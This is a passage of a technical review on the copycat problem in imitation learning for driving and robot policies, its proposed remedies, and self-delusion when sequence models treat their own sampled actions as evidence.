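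A policy that watched the light would get every decision right, but a small light in a camera picture is harder to learn from than the previous action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network reads the light correctly 95% of the time and that the light changes once in 100 decisions. Copying is then right 99% of the time and reading the light 95%. The best prediction uses both. If the driver was braking a moment ago and the network now reads "green", the chance that the driver accelerates is

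$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}=0.16.$$

A policy that takes the most likely action therefore keeps braking even when it reads the light as green. A policy that samples its action from the predicted distribution takes six or seven steps on average to start moving at a green light, and just as long to brake at a red one.

The calculation is correct for the recordings, where braking a moment ago means the light was red then. The imitator's own braking gives no information about the light, so using it as evidence is self-delusion.

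Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can easily recover past actions from what it observes. In driving, the car's past positions can be enough for this, even without a record of the pedals. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, gave their driving network these positions and warn that such a network can "cheat" by extrapolating them. It may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. When the network drives, nothing makes the car start to slow, so it never stops.

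### A brake light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from pictures taken inside a car. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well, while the other brakes only if the indicator is already on.

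The indicator is an effect of braking, but the network uses it as a cause. In a causal diagram, the previous situation influences both the driver's previous action, which sets the indicator, and whether a pedestrian is still in the road. The indicator and the driver's next action are therefore correlated in the recordings, although no arrow connects them. Switching the indicator on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake, so $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{indicator on}))$ is the ordinary rate of braking. Once the imitator drives, its own actions set the indicator, and the recorded correlation no longer holds.

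De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill; Hopper, which has a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, the network that wasn't given the previous action received random noise instead.

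The networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. Both kinds of network had close to zero error on held-out demonstrations in most tasks, so this error didn't show which networks would do poorly. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the held-out demonstrations better but still scored lower in the game.

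The researchers added the previous action to the inputs themselves, so these experiments show that a network can learn the shortcut, but not how often it does so with ordinary inputs.

### Better predictions and worse driving

De Haan and colleagues give evidence from a more natural setting, reproducing results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The expert was the navigation system in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and the recordings contained 2.5 million frames. The imitator saw the view from the front of the car and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed where the imitator's own car had been.

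Wang and colleagues tested each version in eight places that weren't in the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes in each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

| Overhead picture | Past positions shown | Held-out score (lower is better) | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
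|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

In the first two rows, the imitator that saw past positions predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often. De Haan and colleagues quote these two rows. Wang and colleagues give no unit for the distance. They call the held-out score "perplexity", but a perplexity can't be below 1, and their description fits cross-entropy. Assuming natural logarithms, the first two scores mean that the imitator typically gave the expert's action a probability of 37% without past positions and 43% with them.

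The collision counts varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 5.72 around an average of 6.49, so a single comparison would be weak evidence. But the same thing happened with both kinds of overhead picture, even though Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds to get recoveries from mistakes into the recordings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. But ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, should worsen the held-out score, and adding past positions improved it. A developer who chose the model by that score would have picked the worse driver. Adding a road map to the overhead picture looked more like ordinary overfitting, since it made both the driving and the held-out score slightly worse.

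### Recovering the last action from two observations

Wen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in imitators that were not given the previous action. They used six simulated robots and recorded only joint positions, not velocities or outside forces. One imitator saw the current positions, and another saw the current and previous ones. The second could work out how fast the joints were moving, but also what the expert had just done.

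They first measured how well the last nine actions predicted the next one. On every robot, the actions of the imitator with two observations were easier to predict this way than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert.

This could also be a consequence of failure, since a robot that has fallen over may act very predictably. Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the Hopper network. They tried to reconstruct the expert's previous action from the network's internal features together with the current action. The error was about a thirteenth of the error from using the current action alone, so the network had extracted the previous action from the joint positions.

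Similarly, a flight controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command and, when that was withheld, relied on the measured velocity instead.

The effect on performance was less simple than in the driving experiment:

| Robot | Reward, one observation | Reward, two observations | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2348 |
| Half Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1780 |
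| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 2428 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks, because a robot that doesn't know its own speed is hard to control. The imitator still earned much less than the expert. Some of its failures looked like copying. A walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some Half Cheetahs never started to move. Across the six tasks, imitators whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. The copycat problem can therefore occur even when seeing the past improves the result, and comparing imitators with and without history would not reveal it.

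### Cars that don't start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a form of the problem in an imitator that saw no history. Its inputs were one camera picture, the car's current speed, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". It needed the speed to choose whether to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a car that is standing still, for example at a red light, almost always stays still in the next moment. The imitator learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and struggled to start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

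Codevilla and colleagues trained imitators on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the attempts that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most scenarios, the imitator trained on only 10 hours drove best. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so more hours add many ordinary moments and few unusual ones.

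Training was also unstable. Of two networks with the same data and design but different random starting points, one often ran into the vehicles in front, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

Later work on driving has found the same gap between prediction and control. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), planners that used past motion predicted the recordings better but drove clearly worse than those using only the current state. In *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024), simulated cars accelerated or braked too much when their model used full past trajectories.

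### The dispute over the cause

De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to the imitator being wrong about what causes the expert's actions. They prove, under mild assumptions, that an imitator can respond correctly no matter how its inputs are set from outside only if its causal diagram matches the expert's. An imitator that uses the brake light to decide when to brake has the wrong diagram.

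Spencer and colleagues attribute the repeated actions to feedback. In their view, a clone of a fully recorded expert fails only because its data don't cover every situation or its network is limited. Its remaining errors occur mostly in situations that are rare in the recordings, and its own actions then make those situations common.

The traffic-light example shows how large this shift can be. If the light is green half the time, "was braking, and the light is now green" describes 0.5% of the driver's decisions. For an imitator that never releases the brake, it describes 50%. Spencer and colleagues write $C$ for the largest ratio of this kind, here 100, and prove that a clone's extra cost over $T$ steps is at most

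$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is its error rate on the expert's recordings and $u$ the largest cost of one wrong action. If $u=1$ and $C=100$, the new bound improves on $T^2\epsilon$ only for tasks longer than 100 steps. If the imitator reaches situations that the expert never visited, $C$ is infinite and the improvement disappears.

For a fully recorded task, the two explanations are compatible, because the imitator's actions set the brake light. Both also predict that practice in the environment should help. De Haan and colleagues found this with GAIL, which learns while acting. Its learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action as an input, so the extra input did no harm once the imitator learned from its own behaviour.

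The disagreement is about what can be learned from recordings alone. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each MountainCar input revealed about the expert's next action. The car's position and velocity, which the expert used, gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action gave 0.654. A standard test for causes measures how much each input still reveals once the previous state and action are known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, which would mean that none of the inputs is a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action determine the car's position and velocity, so these add no information. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the true causes requires intervention.

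Cloning can also succeed without such a test. Spencer and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with stronger training and different networks, using 25 demonstrations per task. On MountainCar, the clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against the expert's −99.6. The previous action did no harm there, which suggests that weak training caused part of the original failure. On Walker2d, the reward fell from 5349 to 4451 when they added the previous action, but the results varied too much between training runs to show whether the drop was real. The comparison doesn't include Hopper, where de Haan and colleagues also saw a failure.

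When the imitator is missing information, even unlimited data doesn't prevent the failure. If the network in the traffic-light example can never read the light with more than 95% accuracy, it will still learn a 16% chance of accelerating from unlimited recordings. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with infinite data, but they ran no experiments with missing observations and refer to those of Wen and colleagues instead.

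In those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained one network with only a penalty on how much information passed through it, and its reward rose from 820 to 1260 on Half Cheetah and from 592 to 962 on Walker2d. Spencer and colleagues treat this as ordinary cloning with a better kind of model, but Wen and colleagues say the penalty makes the network discard irrelevant information, including the previous action. On Hopper, the same network reached only 473 against the expert's 1780, so a better model didn't remove the whole gap.

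The inertia problem suggests that more recordings alone aren't enough, but it doesn't contradict Spencer and colleagues, whose argument requires data covering every situation. Missing information may also have contributed, because the expert in those simulations knew the exact position of every vehicle, while the imitator had only a single picture. Codevilla and colleagues varied the hours of driving but not what the imitator could see, so their results can't separate the effect of missing information from that of incomplete coverage.

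## What stops an imitator from repeating its last action?

An imitator that can't see the past can't copy its last action, but the past also shows how fast a robot is moving or which drawers it has already opened. Most remedies for the copycat problem therefore try to keep the useful part of the history.

### Testing which inputs matter

Masking the dashboard cures the imitator that brakes only when the brake light is on. De Haan and colleagues automate the choice of what to mask. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ sets of inputs that might be the causes of the expert's actions. MountainCar has three inputs (position, velocity and the previous action), so it has eight. Training a separate network for each set soon becomes impossible, so they train one network for all of them. For each training example they draw a random mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and compute

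$$\pi_G(x)=f([x\odot G,\;G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so an input marked 0 disappears. The network also receives the mask itself. After training, anyone can pick a mask and get the policy that uses only those inputs.

The recordings can't show which mask is right, so the researchers test the masks in the environment. One version uses trial runs:

1. Give every input a weight $w_i$, starting at zero.
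2. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $\exp(\sum_i w_iG_i)$, run its policy for one episode, and record the total reward.
3. Refit the weights by linear regression, so that inputs whose presence goes with high reward get high weights.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the most probable mask.

This requires a reward, which imitation data usually lack, but one total per episode is enough. The other version uses the expert's answers instead. It runs a mixture of all the policies to collect situations, then queries the expert only about those where the policies disagree most. For example, when the brake light is on and the road is clear, a policy that relies on the light will brake and one that watches the road won't, so the driver's answer helps show which policy is right.

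On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the correct inputs. With trial runs, the imitator needed tens of episodes to perform nearly as well as a network that never saw the previous action, while GAIL needed about 1,500 on Hopper. With expert queries, it earned higher rewards than DAgger from the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. DAgger's problem is harder, because it has to learn the right actions from the expert's answers, while de Haan and colleagues' method only chooses among policies it has already trained.

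The method needs inputs that each represent one thing. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs removed the harm done by the previous action in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help in any of the games. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs into mixtures, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Wen and colleagues later tried the method on Hopper without velocities, allowing 100 interactions with the environment. It scored 145, compared with 293 for an ordinary clone, and they attributed this to the difficulty of separating the inputs.

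### Hiding the last action from the network

In their own method, Wen and colleagues assume from the start that the previous action causes the problem, so they need no trial runs. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the history into features $e_t$, and another part chooses the action from them. A separate network, the adversary, tries to reconstruct the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

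Hiding everything about the previous action would backfire. A driver who was braking is usually still braking, so features that conceal "was braking" would also have to conceal "should brake". The adversary therefore gets to see the expert's next action $a_t$ as well. The encoder maximises

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the next action are known. It gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common, because the adversary already has that. Wen and colleagues combine this with the penalty on the amount of information that passes through the network.

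On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, although the error in predicting the expert's held-out actions grew more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. Adding the penalty raised the reward to 1086, against the expert's 1780. The full method improved on the clone for all six robots, but by very different amounts. On Walker2d the reward rose from 592 to 1296, against the expert's 2428, while on Humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, against the expert's 4963. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did much better on some robots, reaching 2170 on Walker2d.

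With camera images instead of joint positions, Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement, and most of the later work uses images.

### Learning from the moments of change

Copying the last action fails only when the expert's action changes, which is rare. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives these moments more weight when training the imitator. To find them, it first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions, without images. Where this network predicts badly, the expert was probably reacting to something.

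In the traffic-light example, a network that was braking and now reads "green" accelerates with probability 0.16. If the moments when the light changes count $w$ times as much, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01w\times0.95}{0.01w\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}.$$

It passes one half at $w\approx5.2$, after which a policy that takes the most likely action obeys the light. At $w=99$, the previous action no longer helps the prediction. The policy gets 95% of the recorded decisions right instead of 99%, but it can drive. Reweighting works here because the weights depend on what the expert did, which changes the best prediction. Reweighting compass readings couldn't help the robot in the wind because it left the best prediction for each reading unchanged. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by the expert's actions also creates a risk, because a demonstrator's mistakes are hard to predict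 and so get large weights too.

They tested the weighting method in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the 100 hours of recordings that Codevilla and colleagues had collected. In dense traffic, a clone with history completed 33.0% of drives successfully, and weighting raised this to 43.4%. A clone that saw only a single picture and the car's speed managed 42.7%, so the method did little more than undo the harm from adding history. When the researchers withheld the speed, history helped. The single-picture clone succeeded on 9.2% of drives, the clone with history on 25.7%, and the weighted version on 36.8%.

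*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) changes what the network has to predict from the history. A memory network is trained to predict the *change* in the expert's action, $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$, from the past pictures. A separate policy network predicts the action itself from only the current picture and the memory network's features $m_t$. Training the policy doesn't alter the memory network, so it can't bring back the shortcut of copying the last action.

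Ideally, the features would contain as much as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already reveals, which is $I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})$. Chuang and colleagues prove that

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})\;\ge\;H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so predicting the change more accurately raises the lower bound.

They compared the methods in CARLA without the speed input, using 25 routes in four kinds of weather:

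| Method | Successful drives in dense traffic, training town | Same, new town |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, one picture | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Clone with history | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Weighting moments of change | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 25.7 |

To test directly for copying, they also took moments when the car was moving and the imitator chose to keep going, and replaced all the past pictures with the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The clone with history then chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, the weighted version in 23.0%, and their own method in 16.2%.

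In one control experiment, they trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which is what the method is meant to suppress, and the imitator still completed 47.0 drives. Most of the gain over the ordinary clone may therefore come from splitting the network in two, and less from predicting the change in action.

### Robots that use the past too little

Many newer robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible sequence of actions remains. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that these policies have the reverse of the copycat problem, in that they rely too little on their past actions.

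Torne and colleagues trained a small network to predict a robot's current action from its previous one, then divided the network's error on the expert's demonstrations by its error on the imitator's own runs. A ratio above 1 means that the imitator's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, as they would be if it tended to repeat its last action. On three simulated tasks, older policies that predict a single action by regression scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored between 0.01 and 0.1. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse past actions. The ratio alone isn't enough to establish this, because a robot that moves erratically for any other reason would also score low.

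One remedy, *past-token prediction*, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain the past ones. When the policy had to predict all 16 past actions, its ratio was comparable to the expert's. During operation, the robot can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose predicted past actions best match what it actually did. Choosing among five candidates instead of using just one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

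On four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another, the new method averaged 70% success, against 15% for policies without history. Policies that had the history but didn't predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. In replacing a roll of tape, the new method succeeded 80% of the time and the other two failed every time.

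### How much history should a robot see?

In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that remedies like this treat a symptom of poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover very few of them. For example, a robot that misses the sugar with its spoon twice has a history that no demonstrator produced.

One test of this used a simulated robot that types a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. Training its image encoder to predict that number as well made the encoder more accurate on new expert recordings. On the robot's own runs, however, the encoder's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

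Big Picture Policies (BPP) reduces the history to a few key frames. About once a second, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) checks whether a certain event has happened, such as a drawer being open. The policy sees the current view and the first frame of each event, so two different histories look the same to it if they contain the same events. Because the vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, BPP also hides key frames from the last 3 seconds during training. This probably helps against copying too, since the policy rarely gets two neighbouring frames from which to work out its last action.

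They tested it on a real robot with two arms:

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current view only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Replace a mug | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
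| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The paper's claim of 70% higher success is a relative gain, and the averages differ by 22 percentage points. Past-token prediction helped where past actions reveal how far the task has progressed. It didn't help with the drawers, where the arm pulls back in the same way after finding a drawer empty and after failing to grasp the key. BPP depends on someone naming the right events and on the vision-language model recognising them. In the marshmallow task, the model sometimes mistook an empty hand for a full one, so the robot pressed the button too early.

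Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question whether full histories are as harmful as this suggests. They trained nearly 200 policies with histories of up to 80 steps, using the usual number of demonstrations, half as many or twice as many. In one simulated task, the robot pushes a block to the centre, moves away, and pushes the block back to where it started. Although the task requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on half the data, but better with the usual amount or more. When the robot could grasp the block instead of pushing it, long histories worked reasonably well even with half the data.

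When Agarwal and colleagues' long-history policies managed to move the block to the centre and back to any of the starting places, they usually chose the right one. The researchers therefore suspect that such policies fail mainly because they handle objects badly when data are scarce. For those cases, they train one policy on histories of varying length, which improved on the best fixed-length training by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

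More data helped in both 2026 papers. In the mug task, the full-history policy caught up with BPP once Sobol Mark and colleagues gave it enough demonstrations. The papers' results differ on the marshmallow task, where Agarwal and colleagues achieved high success with a plain history of 92 steps and only 100 demonstrations. They suggest the different robot and surroundings could explain the difference. The network design may matter as well. Agarwal and colleagues found that a widely used diffusion transformer often failed with long histories, while a convolutional network that can look up individual past frames did much better. Torne and colleagues used that transformer, and Sobol Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer.

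The three papers also disagree about freezing the image encoder. Torne and colleagues train the encoder on short histories and then freeze it, which makes training more than five times faster, and they report no loss of performance. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced the method and found that freezing was part of why it worked. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing made policies with history substantially worse, so their version of past-token prediction doesn't use it. Their 31.8% is therefore not a direct replication of Torne and colleagues' 70%.

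### Can recordings alone be enough?

All these remedies except the method of de Haan and colleagues train the imitator only on recordings. In their paper on unobserved contexts, Swamy and colleagues argue that purely offline remedies can't have strong guarantees, but that learning from the imitator's own behaviour can. The CARLA results don't contradict this, although an offline method completed 52.0 drives and DAgger only 42.7. A guarantee covers every task that meets its conditions, and DAgger's guarantee is relative to the best policy that the network can learn, so a better network design can beat it on a particular benchmark.

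None of the offline remedies has a guaranteed limit on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert. Chuang and colleagues say their objective isn't guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action, and Wen and colleagues call their 2021 argument for weighting "not fully rigorous".

The recordings also don't show which version of a remedy to use. With weights that were too large, the imitator in CARLA sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. With good weights, it drove better than the ordinary clone but had a slightly higher error on held-out recordings, so in practice someone has to test the candidates by letting them drive.

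Some offline methods have guarantees. If someone supplies a correct causal diagram, cloning from an adjustment set provably matches the expert. Swamy and colleagues' method for hidden noise also has an offline bound, although the bound grows with the square of the task's length. The copycat remedies don't rely on such assumptions, and the evidence for them is average results on a limited set of tasks.

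More demonstrations have closed much of the gap in the robot tasks, as Spencer and colleagues' account of the copycat problem would predict. But the history in these tasks contains what the robot needs to know, so they don't test the harder case, where the demonstrator acts on information the history doesn't include.

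## Why does a sequence model take its own guesses as evidence?

When a demonstrator acts on information that the history leaves out, their actions reveal some of it. Suppose a robot's model is trained on recordings of someone who always knows which drawer holds the key. This person always opens the right drawer, so the model learns to infer the key's location from the choice of drawer. When the model later picks a drawer by guessing, its choice carries no information about where the key is, but the model still predicts that the key will be there.

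This error is called self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion in some papers. It arises in *sequence models*, which predict each item in a series from the items before it, as language models do with words. A sequence model trained on recordings of an expert predicts both the expert's actions and the observations that follow. To make it act, engineers have it draw an action from its prediction, carry the action out, and add it to the series as if the expert had taken it.

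### An agent that ignores its own choices

The argument is older than large sequence models. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) describe a designer who has one expert program for each of several possible environments. The designer wants a single agent that behaves like the right expert without knowing which environment it is in. If the agent only had to watch and predict, the best solution would be a weighted mixture of all the experts. Bayes' rule would give more weight to the experts that fit the sequence so far.

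If the agent also acts, the mixture updates its weights incorrectly. The agent draws an expert at random according to the weights and takes the action that expert recommends. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of every expert that would have recommended the action, although the action happened only because of the draw.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, explain the mistake with a story about a statistician. She fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate a new sample. She would never update the model on this sample, because it only reflects what the model already contained. But suppose she gives the sample to the source of the data, which then produces new data that depend on it. She now needs the sample to interpret the new data, but it still isn't evidence about the source.

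Treating the sample as an intervention does what she needs. For an agent, let $m$ be the unknown environment, $a_\tau$ the action at step $\tau$ and $o_\tau$ the observation that follows. The weights become

$$P(m\mid\text{past})\;\propto\;P(m)\prod_{\tau}P(o_\tau\mid m,\text{earlier steps},a_\tau).$$

The faulty mixture has an extra factor at every step, $P(a_\tau\mid m,\text{earlier steps})$, the probability that the expert for $m$ would have taken the agent's action. Ortega and Braun call the mixture without this factor the Bayesian control rule. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting observations from the actions that cause them, rather than predicting actions and observations in the same way.

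The rule amounts to *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. The agent draws one hypothesis according to its current probability, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. In Ortega and Braun's test with ten slot machines, this method earned less at the start than Gittins indices, which took hours to compute in advance, but eventually did as well.

They also prove that the agent ends up acting like the right expert if the evidence for each environment doesn't vary too much from run to run, and if environments that look the same under the right expert's policy call for the same policy. Even then, the rule can be very slow. Suppose a reward comes only after $k$ consecutive presses of button A in one environment, and $k$ of button B in the other. An optimal agent would press one button $k$ times and learn which environment it is in. An agent following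 the rule chooses a button by coin toss before each press until a reward arrives, which takes about $2^k$ presses.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to models trained on recordings. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows the arrangement and always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert already knew the arrangement.

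A model that watches the expert gives each box a probability of 1/2 that the expert will open it. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. To imitate the expert, the model draws a box from the same 50:50 prediction. Whichever box it draws, it again predicts a prize with certainty, but the right probability is now 1/2.

Let $\theta$ be the box that holds the prize, $a$ the opened box and $o$ its contents. Treating the model's own action as evidence gives

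$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),$$

while treating it as an intervention gives

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

In each case, the model works out the right-hand side for both boxes and divides by the total, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The only difference is the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have opened box $a$. The table shows the probability that the prize was in box 1 after the model opens that box:

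| What the model has seen | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1/2 |
| A prize | 1 | 1 |
| A frog | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

The last row is undefined because no expert in the recordings found a frog. Under the intervention formula, finding a frog means that the prize is in the other box. As Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

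The correction depends on knowing the causal order. The same recordings could also come from someone opening a box at random and the prize then appearing in that box. In that case, opening box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and predicting this with certainty would be correct.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this error without explicit causal reasoning because it models how the environment responds to each action, but not why the agent chose it. The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ therefore never appears. The problem arises when one model predicts both actions and observations. Ortega and colleagues compare the correction to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

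### Five slot machines

In a longer example, the model can try again and learn from its mistakes. A *five-armed bandit* is a row of five slot machines, or arms. One arm, chosen uniformly at random, pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The model is given all these probabilities but not which arm is best.

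Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as evidence, arm 3 gets a score of $0.6\times0.25=0.15$, and each other arm gets $0.1\times0.75=0.075$. Dividing by the total gives arm 3 a 1/3 probability of being the best arm and each other arm 1/6, so arm 3 is now the most likely despite the failed pull. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, arm 3 scores 0.25 and each other arm 0.75, so their probabilities are 1/13 and 3/13.

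The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so each pull that counts as evidence multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best by 6. A payout multiplies those odds by 3 and a failure divides them by 3, so a failed pull still doubles them. After three failures in a row on arm 3, the probability that it is best is 2/3 if the model treats its own pulls as evidence and less than 1% if it uses only the outcomes.

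Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on the wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five pulls paid out. In the other, it kept returning to arm 2. In the third run, it found arm 1 early by chance and stayed with it. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms in every run and chose arm 1 for eight or nine of the last ten pulls.

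Six runs are only an illustration, but the loss from settling on the wrong arm can be calculated. A model that does this pulls the best arm 10% of the time and wins 30% of its pulls, compared with 35% for choosing arms at random and 55% for the expert.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, looked for the error in a trained network instead of an exact calculation. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. In the recordings, the lock was always open by the time the expert had finished with these last five switches. The network had to guess them, yet its predictions of whether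 the lock would open were far from the truth. Their measure of this gap was 1.39, where 0 would mean no delusion.

### When does a wrong belief feed itself?

A short calculation with Ortega and colleagues' model gives the condition for escaping from a wrong arm, though their paper doesn't include it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm and $q$ the probability that it pulls each other arm. Let $e$ be the error rate of the feedback, so the best arm gives no reward with probability $e$, and any other arm gives a reward with probability $e$. Suppose the model has become almost certain that the best arm is $W$, when it is actually $B$. It then pulls $W$ with probability $p$ and $B$ with probability $q$. The important quantity is the average change per pull in the log odds of $W$ against $B$.

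The model's own choices push the odds towards $W$. A pull of $W$ adds $\ln(p/q)$ and a pull of $B$ subtracts the same amount, so the average gain is $(p-q)\ln(p/q)$. The feedback pushes the odds towards $B$. After a pull of either arm, the result favours $B$ with probability $1-e$ and $W$ with probability $e$, and it moves the log odds by $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$ either way. Pulls of the other three arms don't affect the comparison. The wrong belief therefore grows on average if

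$$(p-q)\ln\frac pq\;>\;(p+q)(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

With $p=0.6$, $q=0.1$ and $e=0.25$, the left side is 0.896 and the right side is 0.385, so the odds of the wrong arm typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 with every pull. Without the evidence from the model's own pulls, only the right side remains, and the odds shrink by about a third each time.

The condition has a simpler form. Divide both sides by $p+q$ and write $r=q/(p+q)$, which is the chance that the expert picks the worse arm when choosing between $W$ and $B$. The left side becomes $(1-2r)\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$, which is the same function of $r$ as the right side is of $e$. This function falls steadily between 0 and 1/2, so for any error rate below 1/2 the condition is just

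$$e>\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

A wrong belief reinforces itself if the feedback is wrong more often than the expert would be when choosing between the two arms. In this bandit, the expert would be wrong 1/7 of the time, or about 14%, and the feedback is wrong 25% of the time.

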